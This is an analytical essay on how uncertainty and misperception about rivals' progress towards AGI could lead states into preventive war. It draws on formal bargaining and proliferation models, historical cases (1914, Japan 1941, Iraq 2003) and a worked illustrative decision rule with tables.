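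Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Companies in both countries sell AI openly and advertise how much they spend on it, so each government already knows that the other country is investing. But it doesn't know how far the investment has got or what the resulting AI will be able to do. Signs of progress in AI can also be false alarms, which Debs and Monteiro rule out. Their deterrer attacks the wrong target only when it has no evidence, but a government watching AI could attack the wrong target while believing it had proof.

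### Waiting until a programme is nearly finished

The other model Burdette and Demelash cite is about timing. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) study a country that is trying to build a nuclear weapon and another that decides each period whether to attack. The first cannot be sure when it will succeed, and the second sees the first's progress only imperfectly.

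In the simplest version, the watcher attacks if war is worth more to it than the best peace it could hope for. In that peace, it gets everything until the builder succeeds and a smaller share afterwards. Suppose war would bring the watcher 0.8 of what is at stake each year, and its share in peace would fall to 0.6 once the builder had the weapon. If it values next year at 90% of this year, it attacks when the builder's chance of success exceeds 11% a year. Below that, it tolerates the programme, even though it expects the weapon to do just as much harm when it arrives.

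In the fuller version, the programme has an early stage and a late stage, and the watcher sometimes gets a reliable report about which stage it has reached. If the late stage is dangerous enough to justify war, the watcher attacks as soon as it gets a report that the programme has reached that stage. A report of the early stage reassures the watcher. Without a report, the watcher grows more suspicious every year, because the programme has had more time to advance.

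Suppose an early-stage programme has a 20% chance of reaching the late stage each year, and a late-stage programme has a 30% chance of producing a weapon each year, including the year it gets there. If the watcher knows the programme starts in the early stage and then hears nothing, it should estimate the chance that the programme is in the late stage at 15% after one year, 25% after two, 32% after three and 37% after four. A watcher that attacks at 35% would go to war in the fourth year without any new information, and with a 63% chance that the programme was still in the early stage.

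Its suspicion that the rival had reached the late stage would eventually level off at 58%, because a programme that had been there for a long time would probably have succeeded. Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know if it had. If the last step is at least as hard as the one before, suspicion keeps rising towards certainty.

Silence has the opposite effect in the Bayesian example, where a search that finds nothing lowers the belief that a rival is close to AGI from 10% to 3%. This is because the warning sign is more common when a rival is close. In Bas and Coe's model, a report is equally likely at either stage, so its absence is not reassuring. For AI, the effect of silence depends on whether a project leaks more as it nears success, because more people are excited about it, or less, because the government has imposed secrecy. Two intelligence agencies could reasonably disagree about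 this and draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of leaks.

Some evidence suggests that leaders wait to attack until a rival's weapon seems close. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), Bas and Coe examined 219 cases that had an estimate of how long a nuclear programme would take to succeed. A preventive attack followed in about 6% of the cases where the estimate was under four years, compared with 1.9% where it was longer. Leaders were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was short.

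These percentages imply at most 13 attacks in the whole dataset, so the threefold difference depends on very few events. A government that already wants to attack may also be more inclined to believe that a weapon is close. Even so, governments that thought a rival was less than four years from a nuclear weapon refrained from attacking about 94% of the time, so an analyst should not assume that a leader who believes a rival is close to AGI will probably attack.

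Better monitoring does not always help in this model. It makes the watcher more likely to catch a programme at the late stage, but it also reassures the watcher when the programme is at the early stage. The builder may then succeed before the watcher looks again. In later work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a builder that expects one will refuse the early deal and carry on. A country behind in AI could likewise keep advancing in the hope of a more generous deal.

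States would probably also wait before attacking a rival's AI project, since an attack would harm the attacker too and the project may fail by itself. But the assumption that everyone would notice success does not carry over to AGI. Nuclear states usually test their weapons, whereas a laboratory could reach AGI without announcing it, or announce it and not be believed. A government might therefore go on suspecting a secret AGI long after a state in Bas and Coe's model would know whether its rival had succeeded.

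### Attacking after a reassuring report

A suspected country could try to end the suspicion by letting inspectors in. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) examines why it might refuse and what happens if it does.

In their model, one country secretly chooses whether to build a bomb. If it does not build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities, but its enemy does not know how much it would lose by doing so. Some governments would accept the loss to avoid an attack. Others would rather be attacked than lose face, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam Hussein was in this position before the 2003 Iraq war. The enemy's intelligence service reports either a bomb or no bomb, and both countries know how often it is right. The enemy most wants no bomb and no attack, but it would rather attack a country without a bomb than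 leave a bomb in place.

In their worked example, the intelligence is right 80% of the time and, given the payoffs, the enemy attacks if it puts the chance of a bomb above 53%. A country that refuses inspection is building a bomb in 82% of cases. When the intelligence service reports that there is no bomb, the enemy's belief falls only from 82% to 53%, which leaves it indifferent between attacking and holding back. If it never attacked after such a report, building a bomb would become more attractive, so it attacks 37.5% of the time. A country that has refused inspection therefore faces that risk even when it has no bomb and the intelligence service correctly reports this.

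Better intelligence can change this. For these payoffs, the paper's formula gives a turning point of about 86% accuracy, although its example gives 82%, apparently by mistake. Above that point, the enemy never attacks after a report of no bomb, and sometimes doesn't attack even after a report of a bomb. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the overall chance that the country builds a bomb falls from 74% to 11%, and the chance of an attack from 73% to 18%.

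Both countries benefit from this. Jelnov and colleagues point out that the suspected country might gain by leaking information to its enemy's spies, which could be less burdensome than allowing a full inspection. But small improvements to poor intelligence can backfire. As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the share of countries refusing inspection that are building a bomb rises from 63% to 82%. This is because the enemy trusts reassuring reports more, so a builder is more likely to escape attack when the intelligence service misses its bomb.

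The problem of refusal is probably worse for AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. A laboratory with nothing to hide from an arms inspector might still refuse, to protect its algorithms from competitors. Refusal would then be weak evidence of a secret project, but a frightened government might treat it as strong evidence. A follow-up paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), adds that a country without a bomb might want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

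Other parts of the model don't fit AI. Opening a data centre to inspection cannot prove that there is no copy of a system somewhere else. Jelnov and colleagues also have in mind precise strikes on a weaker country, such as Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor, which killed 11 people. Attacking an AI programme spread across the data centres of a nuclear power would be very different. And both sides in the model know exactly how accurate the intelligence is, whereas nobody has yet been able to compare an intelligence agency's forecasts of AGI with what happened.

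### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps argues that if uncertainty about a rival's progress can cause wars, shortening the period of uncertainty might prevent them. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell what their rivals can do or where those rivals' red lines are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI comes sooner, and governments can observe the progress towards it, they will spend less time guessing. Kreps also expects AGI to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that fewer crises would grow out of misunderstandings.

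Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing the idea of mutually assured destruction, talking to each other and agreeing on confidence-building measures, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. Competition also encourages governments to assume the worst about their adversaries' progress, so a government could launch the first strike he warns of on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though it is preventive war in Levy's sense. He also expects companies in a hurry to cut corners on safety, which could lead to disasters unrelated to any deliberate attack.

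Part of the disagreement is about dates. In 2025, Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though she thought systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period is nearly over whatever governments do, so they could shorten it only slightly.

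Kreps's argument also depends on transparency at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other indicators, and she suggests tracking chips and energy use. Debs and Monteiro's model supports her case for transparency, since good enough detection prevents war, but it doesn't support her case for speed. In Bas and Coe's model, a faster programme is under suspicion for fewer years but is more likely to succeed in each one, and the watcher in the example above attacks once that yearly chance passes 11%.

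Brundage agrees with Kreps that transparency is valuable, and wants countries to verify each other's compliance with common safety and security standards. The main question is whether countries would stay transparent during a race. Kreps acknowledges that a transparent country could fall behind a secretive one, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A faster race would make both concerns more serious, because a country that lost a few months would have less time to recover. Brundage therefore seems to have the stronger argument, unless governments agree on transparency before they speed up.

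### Knowing a rival's position in a race

In the models of hidden weapons programmes, one country builds and the other only watches. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which both countries are trying to build the same technology. Each gains knowledge by chance over time, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each country can wait or use the version it has. Using a more powerful version improves a country's chance of coming first but also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both.

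The danger in this model is an accident, not an attack. The risk depends on which country is ahead, by how much, and how hostile the two are, and greater hostility never reduces it. If the lagging country is far behind or only moderately hostile, it does not gamble on an unsafe AGI, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it cuts corners on safety because it has no other way to win, and the risk falls if it catches up. The leading country may respond to a reckless rival by taking more risks itself.

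Stafford and colleagues vary the two countries' positions rather than how much each knows about the other's, but their results suggest that better information could lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that a very hostile country would cut corners if it were slightly behind but not if it were level, that it thinks the two positions equally likely, and that cutting corners adds 10 percentage points to the risk. If the country would cut corners while unsure of its position, learning the truth reduces the average added risk from 10 points to 5, because half the time it discovers that it is level and stops. If it would play safe while unsure, learning the truth raises the average added risk from zero to 5 points.

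A government whose AGI is still years away has good reason to show this to a worried rival that might otherwise attack. If its AGI is only months away, the same openness could confirm the rival's fears, which in Bas and Coe's model leads to an immediate attack. Rivals would soon learn to suspect any government that stopped showing them its work.

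## When leaders' beliefs are wrong

In models of hidden weapons programmes, governments reason correctly from what they can see but still make mistakes. Real leaders also make errors that better reasoning would have avoided. Suppose a government makes a hundred forecasts, each giving a rival a 30% chance of finishing a weapon within a year. If about 30 of those rivals succeed, the government was uncertain but realistic. If only 10 do, it has a misperception, a belief that is systematically wrong. More evidence usually reduces uncertainty, but it can leave a misperception in place.

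The political scientist Robert Jervis uses "misperception" more loosely in *War and Misperception* (1988), to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. Even so, he finds it hard to establish that a leader has misperceived anything, partly because a belief can be judged either by how it turned out or by the reasoning behind it. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had more evidence or reasoned better than the people who disagreed with him.

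A single failed forecast is also weak evidence that a government's beliefs were wrong. If a government gives a rival a 90% chance of reaching AGI by 2030 and the rival fails, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Judging it would require many similar forecasts, and governments will not make many forecasts of AGI before they have to act on one.

### Why leaders misread rivals

Jervis thinks that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that everyone knows this. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and because American leaders assumed it knew it was not threatened,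 they could explain the intervention only as proof of unremitting hostility.

Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. If the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful, he said, the United States would only have wasted money. This leaves out the possibility that the build-up would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. An American official who sees a lead in AGI as insurance against China could easily overlook the possibility that pursuing it would frighten a peaceful China.

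People also pay most attention to dramatic events, and threats are more dramatic than cooperation. A new missile makes headlines, but Soviet troops leaving Finland after the Second World War made little impression on American leaders.

Jervis supports his view with examples rather than a count, so it shows which way leaders are likely to err but not by how much. His view also concerns rivals' intentions, and leaders may make the opposite error about technology. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government could therefore overestimate its rival's hostility while underestimating what the rival's AI will be able to do. These errors would partly cancel out until something convinced the government that the technology was real.

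### Noise and bias

The simplest way to model error is to add random noise to the truth. In the two-period example, state A attacks if it expects its chance of winning a war tomorrow to fall below 0.6. If the true chance is 0.7, peace is worth up to 1.5 to A and war only 1.4, so an attack would be needless.

A's leaders do not know the true figure. Their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Another 16% fall below 0.6, and in those cases A attacks needlessly. If better intelligence halves the standard deviation to 0.05, needless attacks fall to 2.3% of cases.

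A constant bias shifts the centre of leaders' estimates. If A's leaders are too pessimistic by 0.1, their estimates centre on 0.6 and they attack half the time.

| Bias in A's estimates | Needless attacks, standard deviation 0.1 | Needless attacks, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2.3% |
| Too pessimistic by 0.05 | 31% | 16% |
| Too pessimistic by 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| Too pessimistic by 0.15 | 69% | 84% |

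Less noise means fewer needless attacks in the top two rows, no change in the third and more in the last. Leaders who are too pessimistic by 0.15 keep the peace only when a random error makes them more hopeful, and better intelligence makes such errors rarer. An analyst who models error only as noise would wrongly conclude that better intelligence always reduces needless attacks.

Noise in A's estimates can also prevent attacks. If A's true later chance is 0.5, war is worth more to A than peace, but if its estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.1, A refrains from attacking 16% of the time. Noise has little effect when the true chance is far from the threshold. At a true chance of 0.9, A would attack in about one in 700 cases.

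These figures all assume that leaders take their estimates at face value, which they should not do if they know the estimates are noisy. If A's leaders know from experience that the later chance in situations like theirs averages 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that their estimates also have a standard deviation of 0.1, they should settle on a value halfway between 0.7 and their estimate. They then attack only if the estimate is below 0.5, which happens 2.3% of the time instead of 16%.

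This is a good objection, but discounting an estimate only moves a leader back towards an earlier belief. If A's leaders start out thinking that the average is 0.5, they settle halfway between 0.5 and the estimate. They then attack whenever the estimate is below 0.7, which happens half the time. So careful leaders who start out pessimistic attack more often than careless ones who accept every estimate. No government has the experience with AGI to know which average to use.

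Assuming a constant bias is probably too simple as well. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, model leaders who keep an old view of the balance of power, adjust it too little as new information arrives, and abandon it only after a major crisis. Suppose A's true later chance drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and each year its leaders close a fifth of the remaining gap between their estimate and the truth. Their estimate first falls below 0.6 in the fifth year. Such a government would seem untroubled by a rival's AI for years, and its calm would be poor evidence of how it would behave after a crisis.

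### Different starting beliefs

In the earlier example of the warning signs, governments with different starting beliefs, which statisticians call priors, still disagreed after seeing the same evidence. More evidence may narrow this disagreement only slowly. Suppose A initially puts its later chance of winning at 0.5, and B puts A's chance at 0.8. Both see a report with an estimate of 0.7, and each gives it as much weight as its own prior. A moves up to 0.6 and B moves down to 0.75, so half of their disagreement remains. After nine independent reports of the same quality, the gap would be only 0.03, but governments judging a new technology may never get that many. The gap may not close at all if they also disagree about what the evidence means.

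Most models of war assume a common prior, which rules out disagreements that don't come from differences in information. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) gives the usual justification, which is that if people disagree only because they have had different experiences, advisers and intelligence reports, they would have agreed before any of that. The assumption also constrains theorists, who could explain almost any war if they could choose each side's prior freely.

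Dropping the assumption of a common prior changes what one government can learn from another. If governments A and B share a prior, A should take B's confidence as a sign that B knows something A doesn't. If their priors differ, A can decide that B is overrating its own AI, as it always has, and so learn what B thinks but nothing new about AI.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when both sides think they can gain more by fighting than by negotiating. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could lead to this, because it is so hard to measure that both governments might think they had a good chance of winning. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. But theorists disagree about whether rational governments could go to war because both were optimistic.

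Fey and Ramsay argue that they could not. Their main illustration is a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each player pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. If Alice would play with a 4 because it beats half of Bob's possible rolls, Bob would reason the same way and agree only with a 4 or higher. Her 4 could then at best tie, so she needs a 5. Bob can work this out too, so she needs a 6. Two players with 6s can only tie and lose their fees, so they never play.

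The general proof has the same logic. Averaged over all the situations in which two governments would fight each other, their chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must the shares they would get from a settlement. For both to prefer war, their combined chances would have to exceed their combined shares by at least the cost of the war, which is impossible when both totals are 1.

Even leaders who reason badly in some ways, such as ignoring unpleasant news or failing to notice what silence implies, cannot both choose war in this model. But they can if their priors are different enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the dice favour them, and each thinks the other is deluded. Alice then learns nothing about Bob's number from his willingness to play, and both play. Fey and Ramsay prove that any such disagreement has a mathematical equivalent in which the players share a prior but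 process information badly. They prefer to model the bad processing, because simply assuming different priors does not explain where they came from.

Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011 with *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Their main objection is that Fey and Ramsay assume that either government can impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. If a state that is happy with the status quo could always stop a war by making another offer, it would never need to concede anything. Its unhappy rival would be stuck forever with terms worse than war, whereas in practice it would attack.

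In the standard model that Slantchev and Tarar defend, one state makes a single offer to a challenger whose strength it does not know. For example, a strong challenger might win a war with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25, with war costing each side 0.1 of the prize. A strong challenger will then accept no less than 0.65 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.15. If the state making the offer thinks there is less than a 71% chance that the challenger is strong, it does best to offer 0.15 and risk a war, which occurs if the challenger is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call both sides optimistic in this case, and conclude that war occurs in the standard model if and only if both sides are optimistic.

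This stretches the meaning of optimism. A state that is 70% sure its challenger is strong expects to win a war only 40% of the time. It would rather make the generous offer than fight, but it makes the low offer because a 30% chance of conceding very little is worth the gamble. Fey and Ramsay seem right to treat that gamble as a separate cause of war. Slantchev and Tarar argue more convincingly about whether a government can always stop an opponent from attacking.

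Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, offers another explanation of how a government can stay confident when its enemy is eager to fight. The enemy may be eager because it has good intelligence, or because it cares so much about the issue that it will fight against the odds. The government cannot tell which, so it has less reason to lose confidence. When Russia mobilised its army in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials had little confidence of winning but were determined to fight anyway.

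A preventive attack does not require both sides to be optimistic, because the target cannot veto it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, accept that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. In the two-period example, A may attack even if B is certain of losing. An estimate of the risk should therefore not require signs that both governments expect to win.

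### Germany and Russia before 1914

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, was among the military leaders who feared that Russia would be too strong by about 1917. In 1914 he said privately that he wanted an early war while Germany still had a good chance, according to Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2021).

Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, expected a similar timetable. Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, quotes him as saying that even with French support Russia would remain inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or perhaps 1918. So the trend Moltke saw was real. Nobody can know whether Russia would have become too strong for Germany, because the war broke the Russian state before the date Moltke feared. Every preventive war has this problem, since the attack prevents the future that would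 have shown whether the fear was justified.

After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, German leaders became dismissive of Russian power, then grew anxious again within a decade as Russia recovered. Tessman and colleagues adjust standard figures on national strength for the biases in their model and compare the results with German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914. The adjusted figures match what German leaders wrote better than the unadjusted ones do, especially about Russia's recovery. But they tested the model only on Germany and judged the fit themselves, so it needs further tests before anyone could rely on it for AGI.

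Using perceived instead of measured strength can change research results. A widely discussed study found that wars in the twentieth century tended to occur when power was spread evenly among the major states. It put Russia's share of power before the First World War at 18%. Wohlforth says that giving Russia 10% and adding the difference to Germany's share would be closer to what people believed at the time. The study's index of how concentrated power was then rises from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, close to the average of 0.250, and the finding becomes much weaker. He admits that the 10% is somewhat arbitrary. An analyst who measures the AI race by counting chips faces the same problem, since leaders may rank the competitors very differently.

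The clearest misperception in 1914 was everyone's belief that the war would be short. Jervis thinks the Germans would probably have fought even if they had known Britain would join, but that the leaders might well have held back if they had known the fighting would last four years. In the two-period example, a war cost of 0.6 or more keeps the peace however weak A expects to become. If A's leaders expect a cost of 0.2 when the true cost is 0.7, they may therefore attack by mistake even if their fear of decline is accurate.

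Schroeder (2025) says in *Prudence vs Recklessness* that it has long been clear that Germany and Austria-Hungary initiated the crisis, and that historians argue about which aims and decisions caused the war. Tessman and colleagues favour the view that Germany saw its window of opportunity closing. According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that this was a preventive war for Germany but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. If he is right, fear of decline was too common to explain by itself why Germany acted as it did.

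### Japan in 1941

By late 1941 Japan's leaders believed that their country's position would weaken over time. They were broadly correct, because the United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy.

Japan's leaders were wrong in 1941 about how the United States would respond to an attack. Jervis says they expected it to fight a limited war and accept defeat, which made them overestimate their chance of victory. He does not think they needed to expect victory to attack, because they saw giving up control of China as equivalent to national ruin. Japan had attacked Russia in 1904 when its own army put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty. Leaders who think peace will be terrible can rationally start a war they will probably lose, so defeat alone does not show that they misjudged their chances.

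In the two-period example, an error about today's strength has a larger effect than an equal error about tomorrow's, because war today settles both prizes. If p is A's chance of winning now and q is its chance later, war is worth 2p − 0.2 to A and peace is worth at most 0.8 + q, so A attacks if q is below 2p − 1. Suppose the true chances are 0.7 now and 0.5 later. The threshold is then 0.4, so A should keep the peace. But if its leaders overestimate today's chance by 0.1, they calculate a threshold of 0.6 and attack, even though they are right about the future.

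The two beliefs may not be independent either. Jervis suggests that leaders who are pessimistic about the long run may exaggerate their chance of winning now, because they want to believe they have a way out. For the same reason, a government frightened by a rival's progress towards AGI might persuade itself that a cyberattack on the rival's laboratories would work. If the two errors are linked in this way, a model that draws them independently would underestimate the risk of war.

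Some accounts blame the 1941 war between Japan and the United States on a spiral in which each side exaggerated the other's hostility and made threats that confirmed the other's fears. Jervis rejects this explanation. He accepts that there were many misperceptions, but argues that Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan have it. If he is right, correcting each side's view of the other would have done little to prevent the war. Others think a looser embargo might have left room for a deal.

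### The United States and Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

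The agencies had made the opposite mistake before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American intelligence had realised. Analysts who remembered this had reason to assume that Iraq was hiding something again. Some of the reports that seemed to confirm it came from one source, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

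In early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. How much this should have changed a leader's mind depends on how likely the leader already thought a programme was. Suppose inspectors would miss a real programme 30% of the time, and would always find nothing if none existed. A leader who started out 50% sure there was a programme should drop to 23%. One who started at 90% should drop only to 73%, and could still think the case for war was strong.

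Historians disagree about whether the intelligence caused the decision to invade Iraq. Some think that American leaders sincerely feared Iraqi weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Others think that President Bush's government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons and used the weapons to justify it. Debs and Monteiro use this war to illustrate the rational mistakes their model describes. If the weapons were mainly a justification, better intelligence might not have prevented the war, and the case is weak evidence that false beliefs cause preventive attacks.

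### Power shifts that governments missed or tolerated

In the 1930s Britain and France made the opposite error. The supporters of appeasement completely misread Hitler, as Jervis puts it, and let Germany rearm. The British also greatly overestimated what strategic bombing could do, which would have made an early war look more destructive than it was. Jervis thinks war was inevitable, but that if the two governments had understood Hitler they would have fought much sooner, when they could have won fairly quickly. The misperception therefore delayed the war and made it worse. An analyst who counted only needless attacks would miss that harm.

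In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Because of this error, the American government had no chance to debate attacking a programme it knew was almost finished. That may not be why there was no war, since President Truman rejected the preventive war that some Americans called for in these years. But the case shows that a government can be wrong by years about a rival's most important weapon without a war following.

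Cases in which leaders misjudged each other but stayed at peace get less attention than wars do. Jervis notes that scholars are drawn to conflict, so they know little about how accurately governments see each other when relations are good. A historian who found serious misperceptions before 80% of wars could not tell whether misperception causes war without checking how common it is in disputes that end peacefully. Jervis suspects that good relations depend more on routine and constraint than on accurate perceptions. If so, many governments that stayed at peace were also badly wrong about each other, and an analyst who relied on the wars of 1914, 1941 and 2003 would overestimate how often such errors lead to an attack.

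## Turning beliefs into a decision to attack

Leaders who fear a rival, rightly or wrongly, attack only if they expect attacking to leave them better off than waiting. An analyst estimating the risk of war therefore needs a rule that connects leaders' beliefs to their actions.

The rule below is an illustration, not a published model, and nobody has tested it against real decisions. It starts from the three doubts that Patell and Guest attribute to a government watching the United States, and adds how well an attack would work and what it would cost. A leader attacks a rival's AI programme if

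s × q × r × u × L > C.

Every letter stands for something the leader believes:

- q is the chance that AGI gives a decisive advantage (in the two-period example, q meant a state's later chance of winning a war)
- r is the chance that the rival gets AGI first
- u is the chance that the rival would use it against the leader's state
- L is what the state would lose in that case, as a share of everything it has at stake
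- s is the share of the danger that an attack would remove
- C is the expected cost of the attack, including the risk of escalation, on the same scale as L.

If the leader waits, the expected loss is q × r × u × L. An attack removes a share s of that loss but causes a loss of C, so it is worthwhile when s × q × r × u × L is larger than C. As before, the leader judges each of the three probabilities assuming that the earlier conditions hold.

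Suppose two leaders face the same technology. Both think their state would lose 0.8, that an attack would remove half the danger, and that attacking would carry an expected loss of 0.10. That 0.10 could combine a certain loss of 0.02 with a 10% chance of a war in which the state loses 0.8.

| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AGI gives a decisive advantage (q) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The rival gets it first (r) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
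| The rival uses it against the leader's state (u) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of all three | 6% | 51% |
| Expected loss from waiting | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Loss that an attack would avoid | 0.024 | 0.205 |
| Cost of an attack | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choice | Hold back | Attack |

The rival's laboratories are the same in both columns. The believer still allows a 20% chance of being wrong on each point, and is less than three times as confident as the doubter on any of them. But the differences multiply, so the believer thinks the danger is more than eight times as likely as the doubter does. With these values for L, s and C, a leader attacks once the combined chance passes 25%. A leader who is equally sure of all three points reaches that threshold when about 63% sure of each.

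### Bargaining, delay, spying and politics

The rule leaves out bargaining. If the believer attacks, the expected loss is 0.305, counting both the harm from the attack itself and the danger that remains. A deal that required nothing of the believer and removed a little over a quarter of the danger would be better than attacking, but because of the commitment problem, the believer has no reason to trust the rival to keep it.

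The rule also assumes that the leader must attack now or never. Suppose the believer could wait a year, find out for certain whether AGI gives a decisive advantage, and still attack before the rival finished. If the attack would work just as well then, waiting is better, because the believer would avoid an unnecessary attack in the one case in five where AGI gives no decisive advantage. But if the rival spent the year protecting its data centres, so that an attack would remove only 40% of the danger instead of 50%, the believer would do better to attack today. The decision therefore also depends on how long leaders think an attack will remain possible, and a change in that belief can change the decision even if their view of AGI stays the same.

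Espionage may be better than force. If stealing the rival's models would remove 30% of the danger for a loss of 0.01, the believer would gain slightly more from theft than from an attack, and even the doubter would gain a little. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

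Stealing an AI model helps a state only if it can use the model. In its article on deterrence, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even with the same models. It also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has no other way to compete in AI. A leader who has the believer's fears but no AI programme that could catch up has fewer alternatives to force.

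Domestic politics can push leaders toward or away from a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American government negotiating under a Chinese threat could look weak at home, even if a settlement were in the country's interest. They also expect that anti-war sentiment could push the government into a settlement it should refuse. The rule treats C as a cost to the state, but the leader who decides may care more about staying in office.

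### A race in which nobody can attack

Most formal models of the AGI race are about how fast countries build, not whether they attack each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks.

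The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c from dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers.

The formulas in this table come from Abraham and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

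| A country's situation | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, a country no longer gains by accelerating if its rival holds back, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to do so. This is a coordination game, because holding back and accelerating are each stable once both countries have settled on it.

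The game switches from one kind to the other when the shared cost, c, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate, before subtracting c. In the example, this gain is 2. Abraham and colleagues sometimes describe the condition more loosely, as a comparison between the risks and the rewards of being first. That could mislead a policymaker, because the gap between first and second place in the example is 8, but a shared cost just over 2 makes restraint stable. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, so it gains a quarter of the gap.

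Even then, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the example with a cost of 3, it must be more than two thirds sure. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

The payoffs in this model represent what governments believe they stand to gain and lose. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and suggest that later models allow for private information and for governments that read the same evidence differently. The assumption matters because if Washington put the shared cost at 3 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington, if it knew this, would accelerate too, despite its greater fear of an AI disaster.

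They also define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs, and assume that exactly one country develops it. Some leaders may instead expect gradual progress, with several countries close together, and so would not think the game describes their situation.

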